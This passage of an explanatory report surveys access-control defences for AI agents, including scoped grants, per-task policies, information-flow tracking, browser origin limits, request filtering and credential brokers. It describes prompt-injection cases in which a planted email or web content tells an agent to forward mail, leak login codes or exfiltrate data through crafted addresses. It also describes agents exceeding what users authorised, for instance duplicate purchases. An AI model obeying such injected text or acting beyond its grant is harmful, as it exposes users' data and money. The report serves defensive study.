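The airline in Saltzer and Schroeder's example could list a reservations clerk's permissions in advance, but the permissions an agent needs become clear only as it works. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. At first, the agent only needs to find that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of the user's recent emails to be posted on the chat application Slack, so the agent also needs to read other mail and post to Slack. The agent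 could not finish the task with permission for the first step alone, but permission for anything Alice might have asked for would cover most of what the user can do.

### Effective authority

An agent's effective authority is the overlap of the user's rights (U), the agent's grant (G) and the organisation's policy (O):

effective authority = U ∩ G ∩ O

Suppose Mara can create bills, approve payments and edit supplier records. She grants her agent permission to create bills and edit supplier records, but her company forbids agents to edit those records, so the agent can only create bills.

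*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) similarly defines a grant as the part of a user's authority that she delegates under stated conditions and within the organisation's policy. It is safer to work out the overlap between the user's authority, the grant and the policy each time the agent acts, because all three change separately. If Mara moves to another team and loses access to the accounts system, her agent should lose it too, even if nobody has updated its grant.

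### A plan that fits the grant

Different plans for the same goal can need very different permissions. Zhou and Zhang compare two ways to prepare a report from approved records. One plan processes the records locally, and the other retrieves a larger dataset and uploads it to an outside analysis service. If both reports would be good enough, the local plan is better because it discloses less data. Trimming the upload plan's permissions would not show this, since that plan may need all of them.

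Let Π_q(g) be the set of plans that would achieve goal g to at least quality q. If A(π) is the set of permissions that plan π requires, the agent should look for a plan that satisfies this condition:

π ∈ Π_q(g) and A(π) ⊆ G

Without the quality threshold, a plan to do nothing would always fit the grant because it needs no permissions. If no adequate plan fits, the agent can request a specific extension to the grant, offer a more limited result or ask the user to clarify the goal.

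An agent may need some access to find out which plans are possible. Zhou and Zhang suggest first granting the agent limited access to explore, then having it ask for more only if no plan works with the access it already has. Mara's agent might search her mailbox by sender and subject, then get permission to open only the three messages with invoices.

A task may have no single least intrusive plan. One plan might read sensitive files locally while another sends less sensitive data to an outside company, and someone has to decide which is worse. Parkinson and colleagues propose that agents consider how intrusive each permission is while planning. Otherwise, an agent runs into permission limits only when it tries to act.

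### Controls that match the policy

A correct policy can still fail when software turns it into credentials. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user approves sending a particular summary to Alice. The system records the content and recipient correctly but issues a credential that allows the agent to send any mail. Because the credential is valid, the mail service would also let the agent send something else to Bob.

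Zhou and Zhang's condition for avoiding this is that everything the controls allow must also be allowed by the approved policy:

α(ℰ(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

| Symbol | Meaning | In the email example |
|---|---|---|
| P | The approved policy | Send this summary to Alice |
| M(P) | The credentials and rules that implement the policy | A credential for sending mail |
| ℰ(M(P)) | All the effects that these controls allow | Any message to any recipient |
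| α | A translation of those effects into the policy's terms | The recipient and content of each message |
| ⟦P⟧ | All the effects that the policy permits | This summary, sent to Alice |

Controls that block some permitted actions still satisfy the condition, though they cost useful work.

In the email example, the system could meet this requirement by putting the recipient and content in the token, perhaps with Rich Authorization Requests, if the mail service checks them. Otherwise, another program has to check each message before it reaches the service. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) found that common agent frameworks control which tools an agent can use but, by default, do not authorise each call.

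Tools can also change after the user has approved a policy. A tool for formatting reports might start sending them to an outside service, which the policy doesn't allow, without any change to its name or inputs. Zhou and Zhang propose "effect contracts", which describe what a tool can read, send and change. A contract needs updating whenever the tool's behaviour changes, and an omission could let an unauthorised action through.

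### Choosing the smallest set of scopes

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) automates the choice of OAuth scopes. The agent submits a plan listing its proposed operations at each service, such as listing and reading Gmail messages. MiniScope looks up in the services' public documentation which scopes permit each operation, and calculates the least permissive combination. It then asks the user to approve any scope she has not already granted.

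MiniScope sits between the agent and the services. It keeps the user's real credentials and gives the agent only a session token. When the agent makes a call, MiniScope checks it against the approved scopes and, if it passes, forwards it with the real credentials.

The calculation is necessary because scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations are available through more than one scope. Suppose two planned operations could use separate scopes that permit two operations each, or share one scope that permits three. The shared scope is the better choice because it permits three operations in total instead of four. MiniScope sets x_v to 1 if it selects scope v and to 0 otherwise, and minimises

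Σ cost(v) · x_v

while making sure that the selected scopes cover every planned operation. The cost of a scope is the number of operations it permits.

Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on made-up requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox. When they asked language models to choose the scopes, the commercial models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, chose the same scopes as MiniScope in only 70–83% of cases, and most of their errors granted too much access.

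The researchers then found that six of the connectors linking ChatGPT and Claude to other services had more access than their listed functions needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested permissions covering 50 operations when it needed only 32. The extra permissions allowed it to modify and delete email, although it was described in the product as read-only. These findings date from December 2025, and the companies may have changed the connectors since.

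MiniScope added only 1–6% to the time a task took, not counting the user's approvals. Zhu and colleagues did not measure how many attacks it stops or how many tasks agents complete with it. MiniScope is designed to stop an agent with read-only access from deleting mail, because deletion needs another scope, but it cannot stop an agent with permission to send mail from writing to Bob instead of Alice, because both messages use the same scope.

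MiniScope also starts from the agent's plan, so it may find the smallest set of permissions for a plan that is more intrusive than necessary. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) adds that Zhu and colleagues do not discuss whether the best set is unique. If two sets tie for best, the choice between them may still matter to the user.

### Writing a policy for each task

A policy has to restrict the details of each action to distinguish Alice from Bob. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a system that uses a language model to write such a policy for each task. The model receives the user's request, the tools' documentation and context the developer trusts, such as known email addresses and file names. It does not see the contents of emails or files, so an attacker cannot use them to influence the policy. Ordinary code then checks each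 command the agent proposes against the policy before the command runs.

In one example, Alice asks the agent to reply to urgent work emails. The policy lets the agent send mail only from Alice's account, to addresses at her company, with "urgent" in the subject line, and forbids it from deleting mail. Each rule comes with a short reason so a person can check it.

Tsai and Bagdasarian wrote 20 email and file tasks and ran each one five times on a test computer. They also planted an email with instructions to forward messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to another address. Conseca blocked this forwarding in every task except "perform the tasks in urgent emails", where the user had arguably asked for it.

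| Policy | Average tasks completed, out of 20 | Blocked inappropriate forwarding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Fixed rules that forbid only deletion | 12.2 | No |
| Fixed rules that forbid all changes | 0 | Yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 | Yes |

Conseca therefore blocked the forwarding, and the agent still completed almost as many tasks as it did under the looser fixed rules. This is early evidence, since it comes from one planted email and tasks the researchers wrote themselves.

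Conseca protects against injections by not letting the policy model read the email from Alice. This is also its main weakness, because the model cannot predict what the agent will need to do after opening the email. The resulting policy may block the task or allow too much.

### Updating the policy during the task

Progent, the system that Shi and colleagues built, lets the policy change as the agent learns more. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool and can restrict details such as the recipient. Progent checks every call before the tool runs and blocks any call that no rule allows. For the email from Alice, it works like this:

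1. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request. It allows only a search for Alice's email.
2. The agent reads the email. The model proposes new rules for reading recent messages, looking up the user's Slack name and posting to Slack. These rules extend the policy, so they need approval.
3. The agent finds the user's Slack name. The model restricts posting to that name, and Progent applies this narrower rule automatically.
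4. One of the recent messages contains an attacker's instruction to forward the inbox. If it fools the model into proposing a rule for sending email, the proposal is another extension, which the user can refuse.
5. The agent tries to forward the inbox anyway. Progent blocks the call, and the agent goes on to post the summary.

Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that checks statements in formal logic, to determine whether an update narrows the policy. The update takes effect automatically only if the current policy already allows every call that the proposed policy would allow. Even if a hidden instruction misleads the language model, it cannot make the solver classify a broader policy as a narrower one.

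Zhou and Zhang make a related distinction between evidence and authority. A company directory can supply Alice's address when the user has already approved a message to her. But an instruction in a document to copy Bob is a request for more authority, and it shouldn't count as approval just because the agent has read it.

An organisation can also give Progent fixed rules that override the policy for each task. These rules enforce the organisation's part of effective authority, since a task policy cannot allow an action the organisation has forbidden.

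Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks with planted attacks. With GPT-4o, a model from 2024, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. On another benchmark, ASB, it cut the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. On both benchmarks, agents completed about as many tasks as they did without Progent.

In these tests, Progent automatically accepted every extension, to represent a careless user. The low rates therefore show that the policy-writing model was hard to fool, but the tests didn't measure how much protection comes from refusing extensions. On AgentDojo, the first policy alone cut the rate to 2.5%, and human review of the policies reduced it to zero. Only 6% of updates were extensions, so a reviewer would have had few to approve.

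Attacks on newer models succeed less often even without Progent, so it has less to prevent. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it.

### Tracking where data came from

CaMeL controls how untrusted data can influence an agent's actions. A planning model receives the user's request but not untrusted content, and writes a plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. As the program runs, CaMeL tracks where each value came from and checks its policies before each tool call.

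*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Fides, a related system from Microsoft. Developers write its policies and decide how to label the data that tools return. Each label records whether the data is trusted and who may read it. If the agent combines a document that Ana, Ben and Carla may read with one that Ben, Carla and Dev may read, only Ben and Carla may read the result. The result is untrusted if either document is untrusted.

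Before a tool runs, Fides can apply two rules. One blocks important actions that untrusted data has influenced. The other lets the agent send information only to people permitted to read it.

An ordinary agent would soon get stuck under these rules, because reading one untrusted email would make its later decisions untrusted too. Fides therefore hides untrusted text from the planning model. Suppose a user asks the agent to summarize three emails and send the summary to Slack. The planning model receives only a placeholder for the emails. It calls a separate model, which has no tools, to write the summary, and then sends the result to Slack without reading it.

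Some plans depend on what an email contains. If the agent has to find out whether someone has requested a meeting, Fides can limit the separate model's answer to yes or no, which leaves little room for a malicious instruction. Zhou and Zhang point out that even a single word can matter, such as when the agent asks whether a confidential draft is approved for release. The system also has to check that the source of the answer has the authority to approve it.

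Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The task columns show the share of tasks completed when nobody was attacking the agent.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Office tasks | Travel tasks | Banking tasks | Slack tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
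| Fides, no policy checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| Fides with policy checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The policy checks stopped every attack that broke the rules, with or without the rest of Fides. The rest of Fides let the agent complete more tasks under those checks, except in travel. Fides completed about 50% of tasks on a simple average of the four groups, compared with 84% for the unprotected agent. Using a stronger model, o1, raised Fides's travel score from 41% to 68%.

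Many of the failures were by design. Some banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids when the file is untrusted. The researchers also knew which fields AgentDojo's attackers could use, which a company would not know, and labelled all of them as untrusted.

Tracking can fail when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill, Semler and Bartsch (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, built an attack that succeeded even though every agent used CaMeL, because one agent's untrusted data became another's trusted instructions. Their new version of CaMeL sends instructions and data between agents separately. In their tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with the new version.

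### Limits that several agents share

Separate limits can also add up to more than the user approved. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user authorises an agent to buy one item. The agent passes the job to two sub-agents and allows each to buy one. Both stay within their limits, but the user may end up with two items.

The rule that permissions must not grow along a chain of agents does not prevent this, because neither sub-agent has more permission than the first agent had. The system has to limit their combined purchases. If the user's limit is L and agent i has reserved or used r_i of it, then the system must ensure that

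r₁ + r₂ + … + r_n ≤ L

One sub-agent reserves the single purchase before it places an order, which leaves none for the other. Checking the remaining limit and reserving part of it must be a single operation. Otherwise, both sub-agents could see that one purchase is left and each reserve it.

*Bounded Agents* proposes keeping such totals in the surrounding software, where the agent cannot change them. It limits computing costs and irreversible actions, among other things. In *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, Zhu and Wang (2026) represent a shared limit as credits that only one agent can hold at a time. In their tests, the total stayed within the limit despite crashes, repeated requests and broken connections.

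If a shop does not respond, the agent cannot tell whether its order went through and may buy the same thing twice. Resending the order with the same number prevents this if the shop detects duplicates, but the agent may instead order from another shop, which has no record of that number. The system should therefore keep the purchase reserved until it confirms whether the first order went through, even though this may delay the task.

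### Where these limits fail

A model can write a policy that looks correct but allows too much. In an example from *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026), a rule about "the assigned nurse" becomes a rule about any nurse. When a model wrote policies directly, it omitted the ownership condition from 60% of the policies that needed one, and the record-status condition from 44% of the policies that needed one. These policies were for general access control, not for agents, but the same kind of mistake could let Mara's agent edit any bill instead of only the drafts it created.

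Strict enforcement does not correct such mistakes. Progent's solver compares each new policy with the previous one, so it cannot detect whether the first policy was too broad. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that systems usually rely on a language model to turn plain language into policy, with no guarantee that the result is correct. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, reviewed 39 papers and found that none of the enforcement methods dealt with mistakes by the policy's author.

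Limits that are too tight also cause problems. *ActGov* (2026) took policies developed for one type of task and tested them on another. No attacks succeeded, but agents completed far fewer tasks because the policies blocked unfamiliar steps.

*AgentDyn* (2026) tested ten defences, including Progent and CaMeL, on tasks that require an agent to adapt as it works. According to *AutoDojo* (2026), no attack succeeded against CaMeL in those tests, but CaMeL also completed no tasks with any model. *AutoDojo* excluded CaMeL from its own tests on these tasks because CaMeL needs extensive policies for each group of tasks. The zero scores may therefore reflect the policies as much as CaMeL's design. They also show why an attack success rate means little without the share of completed tasks. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends also measuring how often a system blocks legitimate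 actions and how much work it creates for users.

Even a correct policy can allow harmful actions. An attacker might persuade a shopping agent to prefer one product over another when the user has authorised it to buy either. Shi and colleagues say Progent cannot prevent this kind of attack. In Fides, a malicious email could make the separate model write a misleading summary, which the agent would then send to the right person. Tsai and Bagdasarian add that individually harmless actions can cause harm together, such as sending enough emails to flood someone's inbox. Conseca would miss this because it checks each action separately.

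These systems also depend on structured calls, from which software can read the action and its details. Mara's browser agent works by clicking and typing, and software can't tell from the position of a click which supplier or amount is involved. Shi and colleagues leave such agents to future work, but suggest that a policy could limit clicks to certain parts of the screen. Another approach is to filter the requests the browser sends to websites.

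## What can the browser and the password manager enforce?

The browser can limit which sites an agent reaches and what it does there, and a password manager can keep passwords from the model. These controls matter most for sites that do not accept delegated tokens, such as many suppliers' portals. Such sites cannot distinguish Mara's clicks from her agent's, but a browser with a built-in agent can, because it carries out the agent's clicks itself. It can therefore check, record or block those clicks before a request leaves her laptop.

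The browser loses this advantage when the agent runs outside it. If a desktop agent moves the mouse and types through the operating system, the browser may be unable to distinguish its input from a person's.

### Chrome's design for Gemini

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes the protections for Chrome's built-in agent, which uses Google's Gemini model. The agent's planner is the model that reads web pages and chooses actions. The design assumes that attackers will sometimes mislead the planner, so other components limit what a misled planner can do.

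Suppose Mara asks Gemini to find a well-reviewed office chair on a review site and order it from an office supplier. The full design works like this:

1. The planner proposes the sites it wants to use. A separate gating function, which sees no untrusted web content, decides which of them are relevant to the task.
2. Chrome keeps two sets of origins. The review site goes into the read-only set. The supplier's shop goes into the read-write set, so Gemini can also click and type there. Mara's webmail is in neither.
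3. Chrome withholds content from all other origins. If the review site embeds an advert from an unlisted origin, the model never sees it.
4. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, compares each proposed action with Mara's request. It sees a description of the action but not the page, so hidden text on the page cannot address it directly. If it rejects an action, the planner tries another plan, and after repeated failures it can hand control back to Mara.
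5. If the planner wants to open a new site, a version of the critic first checks whether the site is relevant.
6. Gemini asks Mara before it signs in with a saved password, and again before it completes the purchase.

In the Comet attack, the user asked only for a summary of a Reddit page. Under this design, the agent should have read-only access to Reddit and no access to Gmail, so it could neither fetch the login code nor post it.

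Some of these checks are fixed rules, and others depend on a model's judgement.

| Check | What decides |
|---|---|
| Which origins are relevant | A model |
| Keeping the agent within the chosen origins | A fixed rule in the browser |
| Whether an action serves the user's goal | A model (the critic) |
| Whether a page contains an injection | A model, which scans every page the agent sees |
| Web addresses that the planner writes | A fixed rule that allows only known, public addresses |
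| Confirmation before opening banking or medical sites | A fixed list of sensitive sites |
| Permission to use a saved password | A prompt from Chrome, and the model never has direct access to the password |
| Confirmation before purchases, messages and similar actions | Largely a model, which has to recognise that the action is sensitive |

The rule on web addresses exists because an invented address can carry private data to an attacker, as it did in EchoLeak.

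The fixed rules enforce the gating function's decisions even when they are wrong. If the function wrongly accepts Mara's webmail as relevant, Chrome will let the agent access it. The critic can also make mistakes, and an attacker who manipulates the planner may still influence the critic indirectly through the actions the planner proposes.

Parker reports that Chrome's first version was simpler than the full design and tracked only the read-write set, because Google wanted to see how the limits affected real tasks before adding more. Google offers researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating a breach of these boundaries. Parker gives no attack success rates, so it is hard to judge how well the layers work together.

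Even the full design treats each site as a unit. Once the accounts system is in the read-write set, the origin rule allows the agent to change a supplier's bank details as well as create a bill. Only the critic and the confirmation step might stop a change to the bank details.

### Changes to Chrome in 2026

By August 2026, Google had added controls for companies and connected Chrome to Gemini Spark, an assistant for longer tasks. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) explains that Chrome Enterprise Premium now applies data loss prevention rules to agents. These rules inspect data as it moves and can, for example, stop an agent from pasting customers' financial details into a public chatbot. Context-aware access also covers the agent, so it cannot open anything the employee is not allowed to open. This restriction does not reduce the agent's excess access in Mara's case, because she is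 allowed to open all twelve applications.

Chrome's history now marks pages that the agent opened in the background. If Mara denies creating a false bill, this record could show whether her agent visited the accounts system when the bill was created. The history would not show which button the agent pressed, but the agent's work log lists its steps.

Berschadski describes the limit to relevant origins but does not mention a separate read-only set. He also writes that Chrome requires human approval before any high-stakes action. Google's help page for the same feature, *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, says only that Gemini "aims to" ask before it sends messages, changes data or submits forms, and that it may ask the user to take over when a task involves paying, accepting terms or creating an account. The page warns that Gemini could complete a purchase without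 permission, and it calls watching the task the most important protection. The help page is the safer guide to what a user can rely on, because Chrome relies partly on a model to recognise high-stakes actions.

The user now reviews a plan before each task starts, but the agent can still access every site where she is signed in, subject to the limits on relevance.

### Giving the agent fewer sessions

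A simpler approach is to give the agent a browser that holds fewer sessions. The agent cannot use a session the browser doesn't hold, so this protection doesn't depend on a model recognising an attack.

| Arrangement | What it removes | What remains | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed-out mode | All of the user's sessions | Public pages, and anything she writes in her request | The agent cannot do tasks that need an account |
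| Separate browser profile | Sessions in her main profile | Full access to any site where she signs in from the new profile | She has to sign in again and keep the profiles apart |
| Separate account at the site | Permissions that the new account lacks | Everything the new account can do | The site must offer limited accounts, perhaps for a fee |
| Remote browser | Sessions and files on her own computer | Full access to any site where she signs in remotely | The vendor's computer holds the session, and some sites may block it |

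A separate account is the only one of these measures that limits what the agent can do within a site. If the accounting system lets Mara's company create a user who can only draft bills, the agent can work through ordinary web pages without her other permissions. The system will also log the agent's actions separately from hers. Many consumer sites don't offer restricted accounts of this kind.

A separate profile works because browsers store each profile's cookies separately. Single sign-on can undo the benefit. If Mara signs in to her company's identity provider in the agent's profile to give the agent access to the accounts system, the agent can reach the other eleven applications too. A separate profile also gives little protection if the agent runs as a program under her computer account, because the agent may be able to read both profiles' files.

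Products offer different ways to limit an agent's access to a user's logged-in accounts. OpenAI's Atlas launched in October 2025 with a logged-out mode for its agent. Chrome installs extensions separately in each profile, so a user can confine Anthropic's Claude in Chrome extension to a profile with few logins. Perplexity's Comet is a separate browser, so a user can stay signed out of sensitive accounts there. Microsoft's Edge supports separate profiles, and Windows 365 for Agents gives a company's agents their own cloud computers.

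Gemini Spark can use either the user's own Chrome or a remote browser. In her own Chrome, it can access sites where she is already signed in. In the remote browser, Google explains, the task stops at a login page until she takes over and signs in. Spark may switch to the remote browser on its own if she turns off her computer or presses Stop in the side panel. Pressing Stop halts the browsing but does not necessarily cancel the task.

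### Filtering the agent's web requests

*ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) limits the requests that the browser sends to a website, rather than the agent's clicks, because the position of a click does not show what it will do. Whatever the agent clicks to place an order, the browser eventually sends a request to the shop's server, and the address and method of that request identify the action.

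ceLLMate is a browser extension that uses an "agent sitemap", a list that translates a site's requests into named actions. The site's developers would normally write the sitemap, along with a set of policies that users can choose from. Suppose a user asks an agent to view her Amazon cart and check out if the total is under $50. A language model sees her request and the descriptions of the policies, but no web content, and selects the policies that the task needs. She confirms them, and they stay fixed unless she changes them.

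| Request from the browser | Action in the sitemap | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the cart page | View cart | Allowed |
| Send a change to the cart | Update cart | Blocked, because the task does not need it |
| Submit the order | Place order | Allowed if the total is no more than $50 |

The agent could still get around the limit by placing two $49 orders, so ceLLMate can also count requests and allow only one. If the request doesn't include the total, ceLLMate reads it from the page. It also slows the agent down to avoid checking an old total after the cart has changed.

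Meng and colleagues tested ceLLMate's enforcement on GitLab, a site for managing code. The user's task was only to comment on an issue or upvote it. The researchers wrote 12 scripts that behaved like a completely hijacked agent and tried to delete projects, steal access tokens or add an attacker's login key. ceLLMate blocked all 12 attacks. This is good evidence that the filter works when an attack needs a forbidden action, but the test covered only one site and two simple tasks.

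Three language models were also fairly reliable at choosing the policies. On 209 shopping, travel and coding tasks, they picked exactly the right set at least 94% of the time in every category. They had more trouble filling in details such as spending limits, and got 81–97% of the shopping tasks that needed such details fully correct. In one error, a model confused a wishlist with a shopping cart and granted permission to add items to the cart.

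The filter made a series of page loads take 7–15% longer. Writing sitemaps is a larger burden. Meng and colleagues wrote theirs for GitLab by hand, covering 51 project functions, and each sitemap needs updating when the site changes. They suggest that company administrators or volunteer groups could write sitemaps for sites that don't write their own, much as volunteers maintain ad blockers' lists. ceLLMate also doesn't inspect WebSocket traffic, which many sites use for live updates.

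For Mara, such a filter could let the agent create draft bills but block changes to bank details, even on a portal that doesn't support delegated tokens. Meng and colleagues call Chrome's division of origins into read-only and read-write coarse by comparison. But their filter can't detect whether a deceptive email prompted an allowed action, so it would let a false draft bill through.

### Labelling the contents of a page

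*SPIDES*, a research design from Microsoft and two European institutes, addresses that problem by tracking which content has influenced the agent. It applies Fides's approach to web pages, where one page may contain a shop's text, a stranger's review and the user's private data.

The user lists the sites whose operators she trusts. Those operators add two labels to the elements of their pages, one for whether they vouch for the content and one for who may read it. SPIDES treats everything on other sites as untrusted and public.

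In an example from the paper, a shop's page shows a product's price, the last digits of a saved card and a customer review containing an attacker's instruction. The agent sees the price because it is trusted and public, but SPIDES, like Fides, replaces the review and the card details with placeholders. The agent can have a separate model process the hidden content or ask to see it. If the agent reads the review, SPIDES marks everything it does afterwards as influenced by untrusted content.

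SPIDES checks each action against two conditions:

- **Trusted action:** no untrusted content has influenced the agent's decision or the data it is sending.
- **Permitted flow:** the destination may read everything that the agent has seen and everything it is sending. If R_context and R_data are the sets of permitted readers, the destination o must satisfy o ∈ R_context ∩ R_data.

| Action | Allowed without asking the user |
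|---|---|
| Reading a page | Always |
| Clicking, opening pages or submitting forms on a trusted site | If it is a trusted action |
| The same actions on an untrusted site | If it is a trusted action or a permitted flow |
| Filling in a form on any site without submitting it | If it is a trusted action or a permitted flow |
| Running code in the browser | Never |

The rule is stricter on trusted sites because the user may be signed in there, so a click could do something in her name. On those sites, the rule requires both permission to read data and that the agent reached its decision without relying on a stranger's text. When an action fails its check, SPIDES asks the user.

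The researchers built 28 linked websites with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks, and tested five recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic. For most attacks, they assumed the worst case, in which the attacker chose the model's next actions once a hidden instruction reached it. The ranges in the table show the lowest and highest results among the five models.

| Defence | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
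|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5–95.7% | 58.2–91.1% |
| Approval for transfers between sites | 53.2–73.2% | 58.2–93.2% |
| Hiding untrusted content (an earlier design called UCM) | 4.6–6.8% | 42.9–67.5% |
| SPIDES | 0% | 67.1–86.1% |

Wang and colleagues propose requiring approval for transfers between sites. This often fails because many attacks stay within one site. For example, an injected comment might lead the agent to post the user's account details publicly on the same site.

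With Claude Opus 5.5, SPIDES completed 67.1% of the tasks, compared with 58.2% for an agent without any defence. With Claude Opus 5, their completion rates were almost equal. Anthropic's safety filters sometimes blocked documents that contained login details, and hiding those details prevented some of the blocks.

The 0% result depends on correct labels and careful users. The researchers wrote the labels for all the trusted sites themselves, and the simulated user always recognised unsafe requests for approval. SPIDES generated 1.84 approval requests per completed task, compared with 0.22 for the method that checks only transfers between sites. A user who approves without reading would lose much of the protection. Estimated model costs also roughly doubled, to between $0.37 and $1.42 per task.

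Labels are harder for outsiders to supply than a sitemap, because often only the site's operator knows which parts of a page came from other users. Labels also identify readers by site, so SPIDES can tell Mara's email service from a stranger's website but may not be able to tell apart two recipients within her email service.

### Credential brokers

A credential broker signs an agent in without showing it the password. 1Password, a company that makes a password manager, describes how this works with Anthropic's Claude:

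1. Claude reaches a login page and asks 1Password for access. 1Password treats the request as an untrusted claim and uses it only to search for matching logins.
2. The user sees which login Claude wants and approves the request, chooses another login or refuses.
3. The 1Password app sends the login in encrypted form to its browser extension. The extension fills it in only if the page matches a website saved with that login, which protects against fake login pages.
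4. Claude stops reading the page while 1Password fills in and submits the form. If the login fails, 1Password clears the password from the page before Claude looks again.
5. Claude learns whether the login succeeded. It can also see the title, username and saved websites of the login that the user approved, but not the password.

Keeping passwords out of the model's input protects against a common way of losing them. If a password enters the input, an injection may lead the agent to reveal it, and the attacker can then use it from anywhere. *SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of 17,022 agent skills, 520 of which leaked credentials.

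1Password first offered this kind of login in October 2025, for agents in remote browsers run by Browserbase. The Next Web's *1Password lets Claude log you into websites without ever seeing your passwords* covered the release for Claude in July 2026. That October, 1Password (2026) announced 1Password for Agents, which extends the method to personal agents from several companies. It was available first for Meta's Muse and Grok Bot, while users of most other agents, including OpenAI's, had to join a waiting list. Perplexity is among the partners still working on an integration, and the announcement does not mention Microsoft.

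According to 1Password's setup guide, the version for Claude needs a Mac, cannot use passkeys, and may not work on sites with a "Sign in with Google" button. Business administrators have to turn it on. Staff at a company that relies on passkeys and single sign-on may get little use from it.

### What a hidden password leaves open

Hiding the password from the agent does not limit what the agent can do once logged in. If Mara approves a login to the accounts system so that her agent can enter three bills, the agent can also approve payments. If she approves a login to the identity provider, the agent can open all twelve applications.

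1Password's chief product officer said at the October launch that an agent should be able to do its job without permanent access to everything behind the account. The broker achieves this only for the password. 1Password says on its security page that its guarantees do not cover what the agent does once a session exists, and on its product page it tells users to review the task and the account before they approve.

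The session can also outlast the approval. 1Password discards its temporary copy of the login when the task ends, or after nine hours at most, but this does not sign the user out of the website. If the session is still open during a later task in the same browser, the agent does not need to request the login from 1Password again. For the same reason, a broker adds no protection at sites where Mara was already signed in when the agent started.

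A broker is therefore most useful with a profile or remote browser that starts with no sessions. The agent then reaches only the sites she approves, and she can delete the profile's cookies afterwards. For the invoice task, this could reduce the agent's access from twelve applications to two, if both have their own logins.

### Approving one operation

SUDP, the Secret-Use Delegation Protocol, has the user approve a single operation instead of a login. A component called the custodian keeps the secret and performs the operation itself, so the agent receives only the result. Suppose Mara's agent needs to pay a supplier £1,240 through a bank's programming interface:

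1. The agent proposes the payment, including the recipient and the amount.
2. The custodian sends the proposal to Mara's device with a random number that works only once.
3. Her device shows her the payment, and she approves it with her passkey. The passkey signs a code calculated from the random number and the exact payment. The same gesture produces a key that unlocks the stored secret.
4. The custodian checks the signature, unlocks the secret, makes the payment and tells the agent whether it succeeded.

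If o is the operation, r is the random number and H is a hash function, which turns data into a short fingerprint, the signed code is

β = H(label ‖ r ‖ H(o))

where ‖ means joining pieces of data and the label is a fixed string that marks the signature's purpose. Changing the amount to £12,400 changes H(o) and therefore β, so the signature no longer matches. The agent can propose a fraudulent payment, but it cannot swap one in after Mara has approved a genuine one.

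In tests on one machine, a call through the custodian took 1.21 milliseconds, compared with 0.45 for a direct call. These times exclude the wait for a person's approval, which is far longer. To avoid approving every request, Mara could sign a standing approval that expires at a set time and covers repeated low-risk operations, such as reading her inbox. Yu and colleagues have not yet studied how much approval work people would face in practice. They also acknowledge that the custodian will carry out a harmful operation if the user approves it, and that an attacker who controls the custodian while it is working can read the secret.

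SUDP needs operations that software can describe completely, such as those in a bank's programming interface. A website's login form doesn't meet this requirement, because the site responds to a password with a session cookie that works for many actions. Under the definition in *SUDP*, that cookie is also a secret the agent should never hold, because it lets the agent act more than once. To meet the same standard on an ordinary website, the custodian would have to keep the cookie and send each approved request itself. It would also need something like ceLLMate's sitemap to identify what each request does.

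## How can access be rechecked, approved or withdrawn during a task?

A service can recheck an agent's access during a task if the identity provider sends it updates about changes, such as a disabled account. A company can also withdraw access or require the user to approve certain actions. These measures stop many uses of stolen credentials but are less effective against a hijacked agent on the user's own device, because somebody first has to notice that something is wrong.

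### How much happens between checks

An identity provider applies its rules when it issues a token, and most services then accept the token until it expires. With a one-hour token, an agent that makes a request every two seconds makes 1,800 requests under a single decision, compared with 120 for a person who clicks every 30 seconds.

Cancelling such a token early is difficult. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), a post from the security firm ERNW, explains that a service checks an Entra token by itself, using the signature and expiry time inside the token. When an administrator revokes a user's sessions, Entra cancels the refresh tokens, but an access token already in use can keep working for up to 90 minutes. OAuth has a standard way for services to check with the issuer whether a token is still valid, but Microsoft does not offer it because doing this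 on every call would be too slow and expensive. Microsoft also tried tokens with shorter lifetimes and found that they made applications less reliable without removing the risk.

### Continuous access evaluation

Microsoft's answer is continuous access evaluation (CAE), in which Entra sends news of important changes to the services that accept its tokens. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* lists five events that trigger a new check:

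- Someone deletes or disables the user's account.
- Someone changes or resets the user's password.
- An administrator turns on multifactor authentication for the user.
- An administrator revokes all of the user's refresh tokens.
- Entra detects a high risk that someone has compromised the user's account.

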